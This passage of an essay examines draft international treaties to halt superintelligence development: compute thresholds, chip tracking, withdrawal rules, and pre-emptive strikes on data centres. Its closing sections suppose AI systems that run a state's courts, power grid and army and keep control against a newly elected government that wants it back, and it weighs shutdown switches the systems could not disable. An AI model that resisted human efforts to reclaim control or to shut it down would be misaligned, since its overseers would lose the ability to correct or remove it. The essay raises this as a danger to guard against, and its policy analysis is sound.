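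The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council and could admit others to it. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus, so two governments could change the obligations of a country like Brazil, which could refuse only by leaving. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives smaller states a larger role. Its council has fifteen members, ten of them elected, and an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, both work at the institute.

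Developers train an AI model by carrying out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and both drafts limit that number:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Companies could keep using models they had already trained.

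A limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years, a developer could match today's largest permitted model with

10²⁴ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

operations, barely enough to require monitoring. The agreement would therefore also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

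Inspectors would verify all this mainly by tracking chips, because chips are expensive and few companies can make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would search for hidden clusters with satellite images, sales records and electricity data, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors. But the Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The institute's draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to watch each other's territory. The draft on the book's website would let a majority of its council order an inspection.

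A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, for the same "extraordinary events" as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. If this worked, the state would leave without the means to build a superintelligence, so it could not repeat what North Korea did. The commentary also suggests optional measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

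Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. If any state tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Such "protective actions" must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and may not aim at regime change or annexation. Any member could decide on its own to act on "credible evidence", and the Council would review the action.

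The draft describes these actions as self-defence but acknowledges that they may have to be pre-emptive, which is hard to reconcile with the *Caroline* test. Its members promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression. A party that later withdraws will have agreed on joining to remain exposed to such actions, and on Koplow's reasoning that consent might survive its withdrawal. A state that never joined has given no such consent. The commentary cites precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These are good evidence that states take such actions but much weaker evidence that the law permits them.

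### Would a government that understood the danger refuse?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that persuasion would make most enforcement unnecessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments that understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because their own people would die too. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, since its leaders do not want to be destroyed.

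On this view, people who expect defectors are imagining a government that sees, say, a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. If it simply weighted each outcome by its probability, it would go ahead unless it thought everyone dying was at least nineteen times as bad as the wealth and power were good. A coalition of major powers could change that government's mind by making clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their own lives. By the page's own account, this could mean limited military action, or war if the other country escalated.

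The argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and few do. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. At 10 per cent, the gamble is a bad one if extinction is more than nine times as bad as success is good. Most people would say it is far worse than that, but a dictator who expected to lose a war, and probably his life, might not.

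Threats also work best against countries weaker than the coalition. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other could not bomb its data centres without risking nuclear war, and North Korea's experience suggests that even a small nuclear arsenal strongly deters attack. The agreement leaves existing chips in place, so a country that defied it openly might need little time to build something dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give the world a decade or more of warning. They chose the milder plan partly because governments seemed more likely to accept it.

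A mistaken strike is another danger. Under the draft on the book's website, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. Breaking the limit to train a weather model would therefore meet part of the test for protective action, although a strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate. After Iraq, other countries would have reason to want someone other than the attacker to assess the evidence first.

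Critics also worry that governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers to suppress dissent. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but think it is smaller than the risk of the alternative, in which between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if the race continues unchecked, but it doesn't address a Brazilian's objection to two foreign governments deciding who may own computers. A council with elected members would help with that objection.

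The plan may also have come too late to work as written. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so an agreement reached today would probably need those more intrusive controls.

### When AI systems enforce the treaty

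People enforce a ban and can later repeal it, but after a permanent handover, AI systems might enforce the treaty against the governments that made it.

Suppose that every state ratifies such a treaty, and fifteen years later Chileans elect a government that has promised to take back control from the AI systems that run the country's courts, power grid and army. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention Chile cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Chile could plead a fundamental change of circumstances, though the systems it wanted to remove might be hearing the case. It would have to show that nobody had foreseen the change and that the change had transformed its obligations. This plea rarely succeeds. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it when Hungary tried to leave a treaty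 with its neighbour to build dams on the Danube.

Koplow's theory is the best argument that Chile's ratification would justify the systems in stopping Chile. He holds that a government can bind its successors to accept force, and that this force is not really directed against the state because it carries out the state's own earlier decision. Odysseus similarly told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang.

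But Ulysses's sailors untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens, and Koplow likewise expects any intervention to be temporary. He also limits his argument to nuclear weapons and mass atrocities. He discusses the 1977 treaties that let the United States defend the Panama Canal, which the United States cited when it invaded Panama in 1989. The legal scholar Louis Henkin argued that a treaty authorising that invasion would have been void. David Wippman, another scholar, thought that Panama could not revoke the right it had granted in 1977, because that right was too limited in scope and duration to seriously infringe Panama's independence. A permanent handover to AI would be unlimited in both, so it would fail even Wippman's more permissive test.

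Broad promises of this kind have a bad history. In 1960 Cyprus gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to intervene to restore its constitutional settlement. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece, and its troops still occupy the north of the island. The Soviet Union justified its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia with the Brezhnev Doctrine, which held that a country that had become communist could not turn back. A handover treaty enforced by AI systems would keep states from turning back in much the same way, even if the systems governed far better than the Soviet Union did.

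Chile might still owe the other 192 states something, because they relied on its promise. But when an employee breaks a contract, courts usually award money rather than force her to keep working. By the same reasoning, the other states could claim compensation or exclude Chile from shared benefits but could not insist that Chileans remain under AI rule.

If all 193 governments wanted to leave, even that claim would disappear. The Vienna Convention lets the parties to a treaty end it at any time if they all agree. The AI systems would not be parties, so the governments would then owe their promise to no one. Systems that kept control anyway would no longer have any state's consent.

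The systems might still sometimes have good reasons to use force. Chile's new government might plan to build a dangerous AI of its own, or might be led by a dictator who wanted his army back to use against a minority. The systems could justify intervening to prevent serious harm to others, and this justification would be just as strong if Chile had never ratified the treaty. It would permit them to disable the dangerous AI or protect the minority, but not to overrule a peaceful vote by Chileans to govern themselves.

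AI enforcement would also remove a protection people have had against their rulers, the ability of soldiers and police officers to refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI-run forces would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to, and after a handover the systems might design their own successors.

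A withdrawal clause would help only if people kept the means to use it. The institute's draft requires a departing state to surrender its chips within a year. A handover treaty could instead require AI systems to return the courts, power stations and weapons of any state that gave notice. To enforce this, people would need the trained staff that any revocable delegation requires, and shutdown switches that the systems could not disable. A state's decision to stay in the treaty would then be some evidence that it still consented.
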